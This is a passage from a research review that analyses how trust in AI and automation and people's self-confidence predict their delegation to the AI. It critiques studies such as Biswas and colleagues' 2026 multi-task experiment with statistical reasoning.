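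Contrary to the predictions, self-confidence had no significant correlation with following either kind of cue, or with performance. Students with the weaker aid trusted it less than they trusted themselves (average ratings of 2.53 and 3.48), so under the hypothesis they should have ignored it. Instead, they followed it to some extent and did worse than they had alone. Feedback didn't work as expected either. According to the paper's abstract, it increased trust, but the analysis showed no significant effect, and students who received feedback became more confident rather than less.

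The result for self-confidence is weaker evidence than it looks. The experiment gave students aids of very different quality, which made their trust ratings differ more, but it did nothing comparable to vary their self-confidence. The correlation of 0.31 was calculated across all 80 students, so it is partly due to those with the better aid both trusting it more and following it more. And if the true correlation between self-confidence and use were −0.2, a sample of 80 would miss it more than half the time.

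There is also a problem with treating any use of the weaker aid as a mistake. A student who could see both the bars and the cue did not have to choose between them. If the aid tends to make its errors on different products from hers, she does best by letting the cue move her cut-off by

$$\frac{\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)}{d'},$$

where $p$ is the aid's accuracy and $d'$ is her own sensitivity. With $d' = 1.79$, the ideal shift is about 0.47 for the weaker aid and 1.23 for the better one. Students shifted by 0.2 to 0.6 with the weaker aid, which is close to ideal or below it. Used perfectly, that aid would have raised their accuracy from about 81 to 84 per cent.

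Their accuracy instead fell to the equivalent of about 79 per cent. Perhaps the aid's errors did overlap with theirs, or they looked at the bars less carefully once they had help. They may also have been tired, since the aided trials came last. Fatigue can't be ruled out because nobody did the same 200 trials alone. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate, so they feel they should use some of its advice, even if it is poor, and still contribute something themselves when the aid is better.

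The hypothesis fits delegation better than it fits this kind of advice-taking. In delegation, a person must accept one answer or the other, but here she can combine them.

### Difficulty and workload

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, studied optional automation. In her first experiment, participants managed a simulated warehouse while handling a second task. Those with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more, as the older research would suggest. Making the task harder did not change how much participants used the automation, but it also did not lower their self-confidence. If trust also stayed the same, comparing trust with self-confidence would predict no change in use.

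In the second experiment, participants detected hostile ships at four levels of difficulty. Their use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels, and trust minus self-confidence was again related to use. But Patton measured trust and self-confidence only at the end, so we can't tell whether difficulty affected use by changing either of them. In the third experiment, which used the same task, perceived workload and changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence influenced use.

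Workload can affect the choice to delegate in two ways. A harder task may lower a person's self-confidence, which the comparison already accounts for. It may also make her want to save effort even if she still expects to do well, which would lower the threshold $k$ in the comparison rule without changing her self-confidence. A study that leaves out workload could therefore miss a reason for delegating that ratings of trust and self-confidence don't measure.

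Ratings collected at the end have another weakness, because using a system can change how much people trust it. Patton describes a 1989 paper in which Sheridan suggested that people come to trust automation because they depend on it and want to trust what they depend on. If so, trust and use would be correlated partly because use increases trust. Patton's own review of earlier studies concludes that trust and use are too weakly correlated for researchers to substitute one for the other.

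### Automation that improves or gets worse

If trust minus self-confidence drives use, use should not change while both ratings stay the same. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) found an apparent counterexample in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*. Their 80 participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, which was difficult because the ratio was 51 to 49. They gave an answer, saw an automated recommendation and then gave a final answer. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent for half of the participants and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the rest. Participants received no feedback on whether answers were correct.

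Participants rated their trust and self-confidence every ten trials. Neither average changed significantly over the experiment, but their behaviour did change. Holland and colleagues measured how often people switched to the aid's answer when it disagreed with their own. Switching tended to increase in the group whose aid improved and decrease in the group whose aid got worse, by a small amount of about 2 to 3 percentage points per block. Neither trend was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the groups was.

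At first sight this means that something other than trust and self-confidence was driving reliance. There is another explanation, which depends on how the measure works. Suppose a participant gets 70 per cent of images right on her own. When the aid is right half the time, she is the one who is wrong in only 30 per cent of their disagreements. When the aid is always right, she is wrong in all of them. People are often less sure of their wrong answers, so she may switch more readily on those trials. If she switches on 40 per cent of her wrong answers and 25 per cent of her right ones, her overall rate is

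$$0.3 \times 40 + 0.7 \times 25 = 29.5 \text{ per cent}$$

with the 50 per cent accurate aid and 40 per cent with the perfect one. That is a rise of about 2 points per block, similar to the change that Holland and colleagues found, although her trust and her way of deciding never changed. Her self-confidence on individual images would be driving her choices, while a general statement such as "I am confident in my abilities to perform this task" stayed flat. To check this, researchers would need a confidence rating for each image before the recommendation appears.

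In a follow-up study, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) tested whether the trust ratings had stayed flat because participants lacked feedback. They used the same changes in accuracy with another 80 people, but told them the correct answer after every trial. Trust still did not follow the aid's accuracy. People who started with the accurate aid trusted it more throughout, even as it became no more accurate than a coin flip. Self-confidence didn't change significantly in either group.

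Participants' final answers became more accurate when the aid was more accurate, and Holland and Neyedli infer that people kept relying on it. They probably did, but the increase in accuracy doesn't show that their reliance changed. Someone who adopts the aid's answer on a random 40 per cent of trials will see her final accuracy rise by 20 percentage points as the aid goes from 50 to 100 per cent accurate, even though she relies on it no more than before.

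These experiments cast more doubt on the assumption that stated trust follows a system's performance than on the comparison of trust with self-confidence. According to Holland and colleagues, in an earlier experiment with the same kind of aid, people with higher self-confidence adjusted their trust more as the aid's accuracy changed. That result complicates the comparison more directly, because self-confidence may affect how people form their opinion of a system as well as being what they weigh that opinion against.

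### What subtraction hides

Many of these studies combine the two ratings into a difference score, trust minus self-confidence. In a recent example, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), 160 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They judged 40 pairs alone, then another 40 with a simulated face-recognition system that they knew to be 95 per cent accurate. Between the two parts, they rated their trust in the system and their confidence in themselves from 0 to 10.

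Average accuracy rose from 82.2 to 91.3 per cent with the system's help. Carragher and colleagues measured each person's improvement as a percentage of the maximum possible, so someone who went from 26 correct answers out of 40 to 33 scored 50 per cent. This score had a correlation of 0.32 with trust minus self-confidence. It measures reliance only indirectly, but with a system this accurate, people who follow it more should generally improve more.

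The correlation of 0.32 shows that the combined score is related to improvement. It can't show which rating is responsible. Write $D = T - S$ for the difference and $Y$ for the outcome. Then

$$r_{DY} = \frac{\sigma_T\, r_{TY} - \sigma_S\, r_{SY}}{\sigma_D},$$

where each $r$ is a correlation and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. Different values of $r_{TY}$ and $r_{SY}$ can produce the same total. If the two ratings are equally spread out and uncorrelated, all of the following cases give a correlation of 0.32:

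| What is related to the outcome | Correlation with trust | Correlation with self-confidence | Correlation with the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust only | 0.45 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Self-confidence only | 0 | −0.45 | 0.32 |
| Both equally | 0.225 | −0.225 | 0.32 |

The last column alone is not enough to show that people compare the two ratings, because the same results could occur even if self-confidence were unrelated to the outcome.

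As explained earlier, using the difference amounts to assuming that the two ratings have equal and opposite weights. If their weights are $\beta_T$ and $\beta_S$, then

$$\beta_T T + \beta_S S = \beta_T (T - S) + (\beta_T + \beta_S)\,S.$$

A researcher who uses the difference score can therefore test whether the weights on trust and self-confidence are equal and opposite by adding self-confidence to the regression as a second predictor. Its coefficient will be $\beta_T + \beta_S$, which is zero if they are. If the coefficient is clearly different from zero, using the difference score alone loses information.

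A person who rates her trust at 9 and her self-confidence at 8 has the same difference score as someone who rates them at 3 and 2. The older equation predicts that both will use automation equally if their biases and past use are also the same. Williams and colleagues cite research suggesting that operators with high trust and high self-confidence tend to prefer more automation. In that case, the added coefficient on self-confidence would be positive. They also concluded from their own dynamic model, fitted to data from 340 people playing a computer-based game, that the hypothesis does not cover every combination of trust and self-confidence.

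Carragher and colleagues also report correlations for the separate ratings, which allow a rough test of the equal-weight assumption. Improvement had a correlation of 0.18 with trust and −0.17 with self-confidence. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.29, so people who trusted the system more also tended to be more confident in themselves. A regression calculated from these figures gives standardized weights of about 0.25 for trust and −0.24 for self-confidence. These weights are approximate because the published figures are rank correlations, but they are almost equal in size and opposite in sign, so subtracting one rating from the other seems to have lost very little predictive information here.

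The same participants also estimated how accurate they and the system were, from 0 to 100 per cent. These estimates are closer to the quantities in the comparison rule. The system's estimated accuracy minus the person's own had a correlation of 0.27 with improvement, not much lower than for trust and self-confidence. Separately, the correlations were 0.25 for the system's accuracy and −0.11 for the person's own, and the second was not statistically significant. The same calculation gives standardized weights of about 0.28 and −0.16. After allowing for the spread of the answers, a point of estimated system accuracy had roughly twice the weight of a point of estimated own accuracy.

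Chance could easily account for that imbalance, which is about one and a half standard errors in a sample of 157 (three people had made no errors alone and so had no room to improve). Still, the two difference scores look almost interchangeable unless their parts are examined separately. A researcher who asked people about trust and self-confidence would probably report that both matter equally, while one who asked the same people about accuracy might report that their view of the system matters more.

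Participants' average estimates also fit poorly with a simple comparison. They put the system's accuracy at 88 per cent and their own at 64. Someone who acted only on those two numbers would have accepted all the system's answers and scored 95 per cent. Participants averaged less, and 127 of the 160 had predicted that they would score below 95 per cent with the system's help. They may have overruled the system because they wanted to contribute, as Wiczorek and Meyer suggest, or because they felt sure about particular faces. The correlation between a difference score and improvement can't distinguish these explanations, because it shows who gained more from the system, not why people overruled it. Carragher and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could at least replace the rough weights with a full regression.

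## What did the 2026 multi-task experiment find when it modelled both?

Biswas and colleagues entered belief and self-confidence into one model as separate predictors instead of using a difference score. Both ratings predicted delegation, with people delegating more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. The estimates are too imprecise to support the claim in the abstract that belief is the primary driver.

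### How the experiment worked

Biswas and colleagues recruited US adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They received 293 submissions and excluded 53, 18 for failed comprehension checks and 35 for breaking the rules, for example by trying to reach the stored solutions. The remaining 240 people each made ten choices per task across three tasks, or 7,200 choices in all. Each person earned £2.25 plus a performance bonus of up to £3. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the six task orders.

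The researchers set the assistant's accuracy at 30 per cent for grammar, 60 for travel planning and 90 for picture questions, and chose at random which items it got wrong. They picked these levels because participants could tell them apart and because they roughly match the order of difficulty in published tests of language models. The levels are not estimates of how accurate current models are. The researchers did not use a live model because its accuracy would have shifted from item to item, and they wanted every trial to give participants equally clear evidence.

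The regressions use the ratings from the end of one trial to predict the choice in the next. For example, if a participant rates the AI at 55 and herself at 65 after her fourth sentence, those ratings are used to predict whether she delegates the fifth. For the first trial of a task, the regressions use the ratings participants gave just before it. The paper's hypotheses describe these earlier beliefs as coming from the previous task, but its method section makes clear that they come from the previous trial. Because the ratings come before the choice, the choice can't influence them, although earlier choices may have shaped both the ratings and the choice.

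The experiment also measured how quickly beliefs changed. From people's replies to the hypothetical questions before each task, about how the AI's next answer would change their belief, the researchers calculated how many past answers a person's starting belief was worth to her. If that number is $n$ and her belief, written as a fraction, is $b$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{new belief} = \frac{nb + x}{n + 1},$$

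where $x$ is 1 if the AI's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone whose belief of 70 per cent is worth four past answers should drop to 56 per cent after one wrong answer.

People changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as a Bayesian would, so she would drop to about 63. The estimated ratio of actual to Bayesian changes was 0.52, with a standard error of 0.06. Part of the shortfall may come from careless answers to the hypothetical questions, because random error in a predictor usually pulls its coefficient towards zero. The strictest analysis excluded incoherent answers, which left 3,430 belief changes, while looser rules gave ratios of 0.47 to 0.49.

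People who believed the AI was more accurate at the end of one task also tended to start the next task with a higher belief in its accuracy, although this pattern largely disappears when each person is compared only with themselves. Because people update their beliefs slowly, their stated belief can stay well above or below the AI's record for much of a ten-trial task.

### Two ratings in one model

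Besides the two ratings, the joint model includes terms for the task and the trial number, so it compares choices made in the same task at the same stage. The table gives log-odds coefficients for ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with standard errors in brackets.

| Ratings in the model | Belief | Self-confidence | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief alone | 1.82 (0.32) | | 6,720 |
| Self-confidence alone | | −1.12 (0.35) | 7,200 |
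| Both | 1.92 (0.32) | −1.54 (0.34) | 7,200 |
| Self-confidence alone, first trial of each task | | −0.23 (0.62) | 720 |

Ten points on a slider are 0.1 on the rescaled rating. In the joint model, ten more points of belief therefore multiply the odds of delegating by

$$e^{0.192} \approx 1.21,$$

and ten more points of self-confidence multiply them by

$$e^{-0.154} \approx 0.86.$$

If a participant has a 30 per cent chance of delegating, a ten-point rise in her belief about the AI's accuracy raises that chance to 34 per cent. A ten-point fall in her self-confidence instead raises it to 33 per cent. Biswas and colleagues also fitted the joint model with a second method, which allows for the similarity between one person's choices, and got nearly the same coefficients (1.85 for belief and −1.47 for self-confidence).

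Neither rating comes close to determining the choice. Under the comparison rule, each coefficient on this scale should have size $100/s$, where $s$ is the spread of the random disturbance in rating points. A coefficient of 1.92 corresponds to a spread of about 52 points, and one of 1.54 to about 65, both very large on a 100-point scale. Even if the participant's belief rises by 20 points and her self-confidence falls by 20, her odds of delegating only double, which raises her chance from 30 to 46 per cent.

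Individuals may follow their own ratings more closely than the model estimates, because it gives everyone the same baseline tendency to delegate. If people have different thresholds for giving up control, pooling their choices tends to make the link between ratings and delegation look weaker than it is for any one person. There is some evidence of such differences. When the researchers added personality measures to the belief-only model, one more point on the five-point scale of propensity to trust automation raised the odds of delegating by about a third, as much as 17 more points of belief would. That estimate only just reached statistical significance, and the model did not include self-confidence.

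The belief-only model covers 480 fewer choices than the joint model, which covers all 7,200, and the paper does not explain why. Missing belief ratings can't be the reason, because the joint model needs those ratings too. The gap equals the total number of trials for 16 participants, or two trials for each of the 240, but nothing in the paper supports either explanation. The models may also differ in their controls. Only the belief-only model's table lists the task's position in the sequence as a control, although the stated formula for the self-confidence models includes it.

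As a result, we can't attribute the rise in the belief coefficient from 1.82 to 1.92 purely to adding self-confidence. This matters little, since the rise is about a third of a standard error. The self-confidence coefficient changes more, from −1.12 to −1.54, and both estimates come from 7,200 choices. We would expect a change in this direction if people who rate themselves highly also tend to rate the AI highly.

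### Conflicting conclusions

Biswas and colleagues summarise these results inconsistently. In the abstract, they write that beliefs about AI accuracy primarily drive delegation, "though confidence independently reduces reliance when beliefs are held constant". In the introduction, they write that belief predicted delegation but self-confidence did not "once beliefs were controlled". In the results section, they report that self-confidence did predict delegation when the statistical model also included belief, and they describe the two judgements as competing drivers.

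The statement in the introduction looks like a mistake. In the joint model, the self-confidence coefficient is about 4.5 standard errors from zero, and controlling for belief made the coefficient larger.

In their summary of the hypotheses, Biswas and colleagues call their prediction about self-confidence only "partially supported", because the effect was robust only when they controlled for belief about AI accuracy. But in their introduction, the preregistered hypothesis is that higher self-confidence reduces delegation when belief is held constant. The joint model tests exactly that, and the result clearly supports it.

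Self-confidence on its own had a clear effect across all the trials, with a coefficient of −1.12, more than three standard errors from zero. The paper's discussion nonetheless calls this effect "mixed", which must refer to the first trials, where the estimate was −0.23 and not significant.

That estimate is too uncertain to show that self-confidence had no effect at the start of a task. Its standard error is 0.62, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1.45 to 0.99. Ten more points of self-confidence could therefore multiply the odds of delegating by anything from 0.87 to 1.10. The interval includes −1.12, the coefficient across all trials. If that were also the true coefficient on first trials, a test this imprecise would fail to detect it more than half the time.

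The first-trial model also leaves out belief, and the paper gives no belief coefficient for the same 720 choices. Self-confidence may matter less before people have had any feedback, and belief may too, since people haven't yet seen any of the AI's work on that task. We can't tell from these results whether either is true.

### Does belief count for more?

Self-confidence and belief about AI accuracy both predict delegation, so the remaining disagreement is over whether one of them "primarily" drives it. Biswas and colleagues predicted the direction of each effect but not which would be larger, and they report no test of the difference. Their published coefficients allow an approximate test.

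The coefficients differ in size by $1.92 - 1.54 = 0.38$. The standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{0.32^2 + 0.34^2 + 2\rho \times 0.32 \times 0.34},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors in the two estimates. If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is zero and the standard error is about 0.47. The difference is then only 0.8 standard errors from zero. If the true weights were equal, chance would produce a difference at least this large about four times in ten.

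The paper does not report $\rho$, and a negative value would make the estimate of the difference more precise. The difference would be significant at the 5 per cent level only if its standard error were below about 0.19, which requires a $\rho$ of about −0.83 or lower. At a $\rho$ of −0.5, the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors from zero.

The errors in the two coefficients are very unlikely to have a correlation as extreme as −0.83. Such errors tend to be negatively correlated when the predictors are positively correlated, and to about the same degree, so belief and self-confidence would need a correlation of around 0.83 after allowing for task and trial. Their effects would then be hard to separate, and including both in the model would increase each standard error by roughly 80 per cent. But the standard error for belief stayed at 0.32, and the one for self-confidence went from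 0.35 to 0.34.

The data therefore fit the equal weights that the comparison rule predicts, but don't prove that the weights are equal. If the errors are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of belief's weight to self-confidence's runs from about 0.7 to 2.3. Belief could count for twice as much as self-confidence, or self-confidence for a third more than belief. If the true difference were 0.38, a similar study would need about 2,800 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Biswas and colleagues promised to release their data and code on publication, which would let anyone calculate $\rho$ and replace this approximation with an exact test.

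Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the mismatch between the two questions alone could make the coefficient on belief up to twice as large.

"Primarily" could instead mean that belief explains a larger share of the variation in delegation. The paper doesn't give the standard deviations needed to check this. If the two ratings were uncorrelated, these coefficients would mean that belief explained more when both ratings were equally spread out, and that the two explained equal shares when self-confidence varied about 25 per cent more widely than belief.

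The paper's plots don't show which effect is larger either. In a caption, the researchers describe the effect of self-confidence as smaller than that of belief, but the vertical axis for predicted delegation runs from 0 to 40 per cent in the belief plot and from 10 to 70 per cent in the self-confidence plot. The same coefficient produces a steeper curve around 50 per cent than around 10 per cent, so comparing the slopes by eye would be misleading.

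The researchers suggest that correcting people's beliefs about an AI may affect reliance more than small improvements in its accuracy. They also recommend helping people understand the task, so that an assertive system doesn't undermine their confidence. If the coefficients from the joint model are causal, lowering an inflated belief about the AI's accuracy by 20 points would reduce the odds of delegating by about 32 per cent, and raising overly low self-confidence by 20 points would reduce them by about 27 per cent. These effects are similar in size, so they don't justify neglecting self-confidence.

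### The AI's accuracy changed with the task

The assistant was always worst at grammar and best at picture questions, so any difference in delegation between the two tasks could be due to the assistant's record or to something about the tasks. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not equalise difficulty and that people may have felt more competent at grammar.

In the belief-only model, when people stated the same belief about the AI, the odds of delegating were more than twice as high for a travel plan as for a grammar item, and more than three times as high for a picture question. Within the grammar task, belief would have to rise by about 45 points to produce the first increase and about 65 points to produce the second.

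Self-confidence may explain part of this difference, because people who felt unsure about the pictures would have had more reason to delegate them. The paper doesn't report the joint model's task coefficients, which would show how much of the difference remains after allowing for self-confidence. Effort is another possible explanation, especially for travel planning, where participants who kept the task had to plan a whole day. People may also have noticed how well the AI was doing without fully adjusting the slider, which would fit their slow updating.

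That last possibility bears on another claim in the abstract, that people rely on AI based on their beliefs "rather than objective performance". At a given level of belief, people delegated least where the AI was right 30 per cent of the time and most where it was right 90 per cent of the time. This would be expected if performance affected choices in ways the ratings missed, although the nature of the tasks could also have produced it. The researchers planned to test the claim by adding a variable to the delegation model for whether the AI had just been right, but they don't report the result. Their published tests of objective performance concern people's belief at the start of the next task.

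Including task terms also changes which variation is used to estimate the belief coefficient. The terms absorb the average differences in delegation between tasks, including any part that came from the scripted accuracy levels. The estimate then relies on differences between people doing the same task and changes from one trial to the next. Some of this variation is effectively random, since chance decided when the AI made its mistakes, but some reflects what participants were like before the experiment. So although the researchers controlled the AI's accuracy, the coefficient of 1.92 is not simply the effect of an experimental change in belief.

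The researchers defend tying accuracy to task by saying that each person had to experience several accuracy levels so that they could study how beliefs carry over. But they could have varied which task had which accuracy level between groups and still had everyone experience all three levels. For example, one group could have had an assistant that was right 90 per cent of the time on grammar, 30 per cent on travel and 60 per cent on pictures, with other groups getting other combinations.

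Belief's weight also varied between tasks. In a model without self-confidence, its coefficient was 2.10 for grammar, 1.42 for travel and 1.18 for picture questions. Biswas and colleagues attribute the low figure for pictures to a ceiling effect, in which people already delegated those questions so often that belief could add little. But a ceiling on delegation wouldn't by itself lower the coefficient, which measures changes in log odds, and log odds have no upper limit. Delegation also doesn't seem to have been near a ceiling, since the axis in their plot of delegation against belief ends at 40 per cent. Perhaps the coefficient was low because most people thought well of an AI that was nearly always right, and the remaining differences in their ratings were largely noise.

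The researchers also planned separate models of self-confidence for each task, but the paper doesn't report their coefficients. For picture questions, belief's 1.18 is smaller than the 1.54 for self-confidence across all tasks. The two figures come from different models, so they don't show that self-confidence mattered more for those questions. It remains possible that belief matters more in some tasks and self-confidence in others.

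## Why do self-confidence and belief about the AI move together?

The results of Biswas and colleagues' joint model are weak evidence that people who rate themselves highly also tend to rate the AI highly, but the paper doesn't report the correlation between the two ratings. Among Carragher and colleagues' participants, trust and self-confidence had a correlation of 0.29.

Self-confidence and belief about the AI can be correlated within-person, when a person's two ratings rise and fall together from one moment to the next, or between-person, when people who give one high rating tend to give the other as well. Researchers have found several things that could produce either kind of correlation, and a few that would make one rating rise as the other falls. The reason for the correlation matters because a regression that includes only one of the ratings partly picks up the effect of the other.

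### Items that look hard

A long sentence full of subordinate clauses looks difficult to check, so a participant may doubt both her own judgment of it and the AI's, even though a sentence that is hard for people isn't necessarily hard for an AI.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this "human projection". They tested it with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of the chatbot, solved 82 per cent of the problems, compared with 67 per cent for the average person. Its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem.

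The researchers then paid 911 people to predict how well ChatGPT would do on particular problems, and another 222 to predict how well a randomly chosen person would do. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 points higher, participants' estimates were 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. Participants expected a problem's difficulty for people to affect ChatGPT about half as much as it would affect a person, but it had no effect on ChatGPT's actual performance.

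These participants were judging a stranger or an AI, not themselves. But if people judge their own chances much as they judge a stranger's, a problem that 60 people in 100 fail, instead of 20, would lower self-confidence by 26 points and belief by 13. The two ratings would then be positively correlated across problems. Suppose that difficulty has a standard deviation of 20 points, and so does each rating. Difficulty alone would produce a correlation of

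$$\frac{(0.65 \times 20)(0.32 \times 20)}{20 \times 20} \approx 0.21.$$

In this example, the harder problem widens the gap between belief and self-confidence by 13 points, so the participant is more likely to delegate it. But if the AI's accuracy doesn't depend on difficulty, her belief should not have fallen, and the gap should have widened by 26 points. Someone who judges the AI this way will tend to delegate too few hard problems and too many easy ones.

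In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people choose repeatedly between an AI and another person to solve two sets of problems. People solved 78 per cent of the easy set and 23 per cent of the hard set, while the AI solved 66 per cent of each, so it was best to use the AI only for the hard set. After 60 choices with feedback, 34 per cent of participants gave the AI both sets if it had a name and a human-like manner, compared with 15 per cent if the researchers had presented it as a "black box". Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the difference to weaker projection onto the black-box AI. If they are right, a less human-like AI might also weaken the correlation between self-confidence and belief about the AI, but participants in this experiment chose between the AI and another person, not between the AI and themselves.

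An item's difficulty can affect participants' ratings of both themselves and the AI only if they see the item before giving the ratings. Spitzer and Holstein asked for both ratings while the case was on the screen, so this could have happened in their study. Biswas and colleagues asked before the next item appeared, so that item's difficulty could not affect the ratings, but the general difficulty of the task still could. Even with task terms in the model, a person who finds grammar unusually hard might rate both herself and the AI lower than other participants do.

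### An AI that agrees

People often use an AI without learning whether its answers were right, so they may judge it by whether it agrees with them, especially when they feel sure. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. Suppose a person is 80 per cent sure of her answer to a question with two possible answers. If an adviser disagrees, she should think the adviser has a 20 per cent chance of being right. If she were only 55 per cent sure, that chance would be 45 per cent, and she would learn little from the disagreement.

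A simplified version of this idea shows how it could link belief to self-confidence. Let $c$ be a person's average self-confidence, written as a fraction, and let $g$ be the share of items on which the AI agrees with her, whatever her confidence. If she forms her belief $b$ by averaging the AI's apparent chance of being right over all the items, then

$$b = gc + (1-g)(1-c) = (1-g) + (2g-1)\,c.$$

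A person's belief about the AI's accuracy therefore rises with her self-confidence if the AI agrees with her more than half the time. With 90 per cent agreement, someone who is 90 per cent sure of her answers would put the AI's accuracy at 82 per cent, and someone who is 60 per cent sure would put it at 58 per cent. With 45 per cent agreement, the more confident person would rate the AI slightly lower, at 46 per cent compared with 49.

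Pescetelli and Yeung looked for this kind of learning in 46 volunteers, using virtual human advisers, not AI. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, judged which contained more and said how sure they were. They then heard from one of four advisers and gave a final answer. Two advisers were right 80 per cent of the time, and the other two were right 60 per cent of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest got no feedback on individual answers.

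Participants trusted the more accurate advisers more and were more influenced by them, and feedback made no significant difference to either result. Among participants who received no feedback, accuracy clearly affected how far they followed an adviser, but its effect on stated trust was not significant ($p = 0.07$). So people could learn something about advisers without being told who was right.

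That experiment doesn't show that they used their own confidence to do so. In simulations, counting agreements favoured the same advisers as weighting each agreement by the participant's confidence. The two methods give different results when an adviser tends to make the same mistakes as the participant, so Pescetelli and Yeung ran two further experiments with such advisers. They concluded that a model using confidence explains the main patterns.

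More direct evidence about AI comes from Lu and Yin (2021), *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. They asked 301 people to predict whether speed daters wanted to see their partners again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. The first 20 cases were ones on which pilot participants had mostly agreed and felt confident. Depending on the group, the model gave the majority's answer on 40, 70 or 100 per cent of these cases.

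The model was right on 70 per cent of cases in every group. To keep its accuracy constant, whenever the researchers made it disagree with a correct majority, they also made it disagree with a mistaken one. Participants received no feedback, and all groups saw identical predictions for the last ten cases, which people were less sure about.

People who had seen more agreement rated the model as more accurate and trusted it more. On the last ten cases, the high-agreement group also switched to the model's answer more often than the low-agreement group, by about half a standard deviation. The effect appeared whether the model was right or wrong.

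Agreement can raise self-confidence too. If someone is 70 per cent sure of an answer and thinks an AI is 80 per cent accurate, learning that the AI agrees should make her about 90 per cent sure, provided that its errors are independent of hers. If some of that extra confidence carries over to the next item, agreement will raise her ratings of both herself and the AI, and disagreement will lower both. This would produce a positive within-person correlation even in someone who gave every agreement the same weight.

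In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants how accurate the model had been on the first 20 cases. After that, its accuracy affected how much they relied on it, but its earlier agreement with them had no significant effect. Agreement should therefore have mattered little in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, where participants saw the correct answer after every trial. Agreement couldn't have affected ratings in Spitzer and Holstein's experiment, because participants never saw the AI's answers.

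### Copying the AI's confidence

Many AI systems display a confidence level for an answer, and people's own confidence can move towards it. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people did the same kind of income-prediction task that Spitzer and Holstein used. They answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone, and rated their confidence in every answer. When working with the AI, they gave this rating before seeing its answer to the same question. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time and displayed an average confidence of 80.4 per cent.

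The researchers measured the distance between each participant's average self-confidence and the AI's 80.4 per cent. These are the reductions in that distance compared with the first part, in standard deviations:

| Feedback on answers | While working with the AI | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| After every question | 0.32 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Both groups together | 0.42 | 0.30 |

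Some participants' confidence moved toward the AI's, falling if it had been higher and rising if it had been lower. This happened whether the AI advised them, competed with them for the final answer or made every decision while they watched, with no significant difference between these roles. Li and colleagues think people imitate an AI's confidence as they imitate other people's. Participants' accuracy did not change significantly between the parts of the study, so improvement doesn't explain why some became more confident.

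The experiment randomised feedback and the AI's role, but not how confident the AI appeared. Every participant saw an AI whose confidence averaged close to 80 per cent. Because this is near the midpoint of the 51-to-100 scale, about 75, participants' average confidence would also move closer to 80 if they gave less extreme ratings as they got used to the task. The gap between their confidence and the AI's narrowed during the part with the AI, which fits imitation better than a slow drift, but a stronger test would show some people an AI with 60 per cent confidence and others one with 95.

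For alignment to produce a correlation, the AI's displayed confidence must also affect belief about the AI. Rechkemmer and Yin found in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* that displayed confidence significantly affects what people believe about a model. People who use an AI that displays high confidence should therefore tend to rate both the AI and themselves higher than people who use one that displays low confidence. When everyone uses the same AI, alignment should mainly make people's self-confidence more similar.

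Shared mistakes can also link the two ratings. Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Chong and colleagues in which an AI adviser became less accurate. People then made more errors in their joint decisions with the AI, and the negative feedback made them less confident in themselves. If they also noticed that the AI was getting worse, both ratings would have fallen together. So feedback can weaken one link between the ratings by giving people something to go by other than the AI's confidence. But it can create another link when it covers only the joint answer.

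### Comparing oneself with the AI

People often judge their own ability by comparing themselves with others, so a low opinion of an AI can make them feel more capable, which would produce a negative correlation between self-confidence and belief about the AI. Reich and Teeny tested this idea in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, with 11 experiments and 6,801 people. They showed participants identical content and said that either generative AI or another survey participant had made it. Participants rated the creator's ability and their confidence that they could have done better, both from 1 to 7.

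| Content | Could do better: AI label | Could do better: human label | Creator's ability: AI label | Creator's ability: human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 3.71 | 3.24 | 3.94 | 4.57 |
| Drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 | 4.63 | 5.78 |
| Poem | 3.74 | 2.91 | 3.88 | 4.56 |
| Story | 5.00 | 3.90 | 2.86 | 3.77 |
| Cartoon caption | 3.77 | 3.05 | 3.85 | 4.56 |
| Factual paragraph about rain | 3.05 | 3.03 | 5.04 | 5.19 |

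For every piece of creative work, the AI label lowered ratings of the creator and raised people's confidence that they could do better. Neither effect was significant for the factual paragraph.

The change in self-confidence affected what people did. After reading the story, 23.5 per cent of those who thought AI had written it were willing to write one themselves, compared with 14.5 per cent of those who thought a person had. But their confidence didn't reflect greater ability, because when participants wrote cartoon captions, outside raters found the two groups' captions equally funny.

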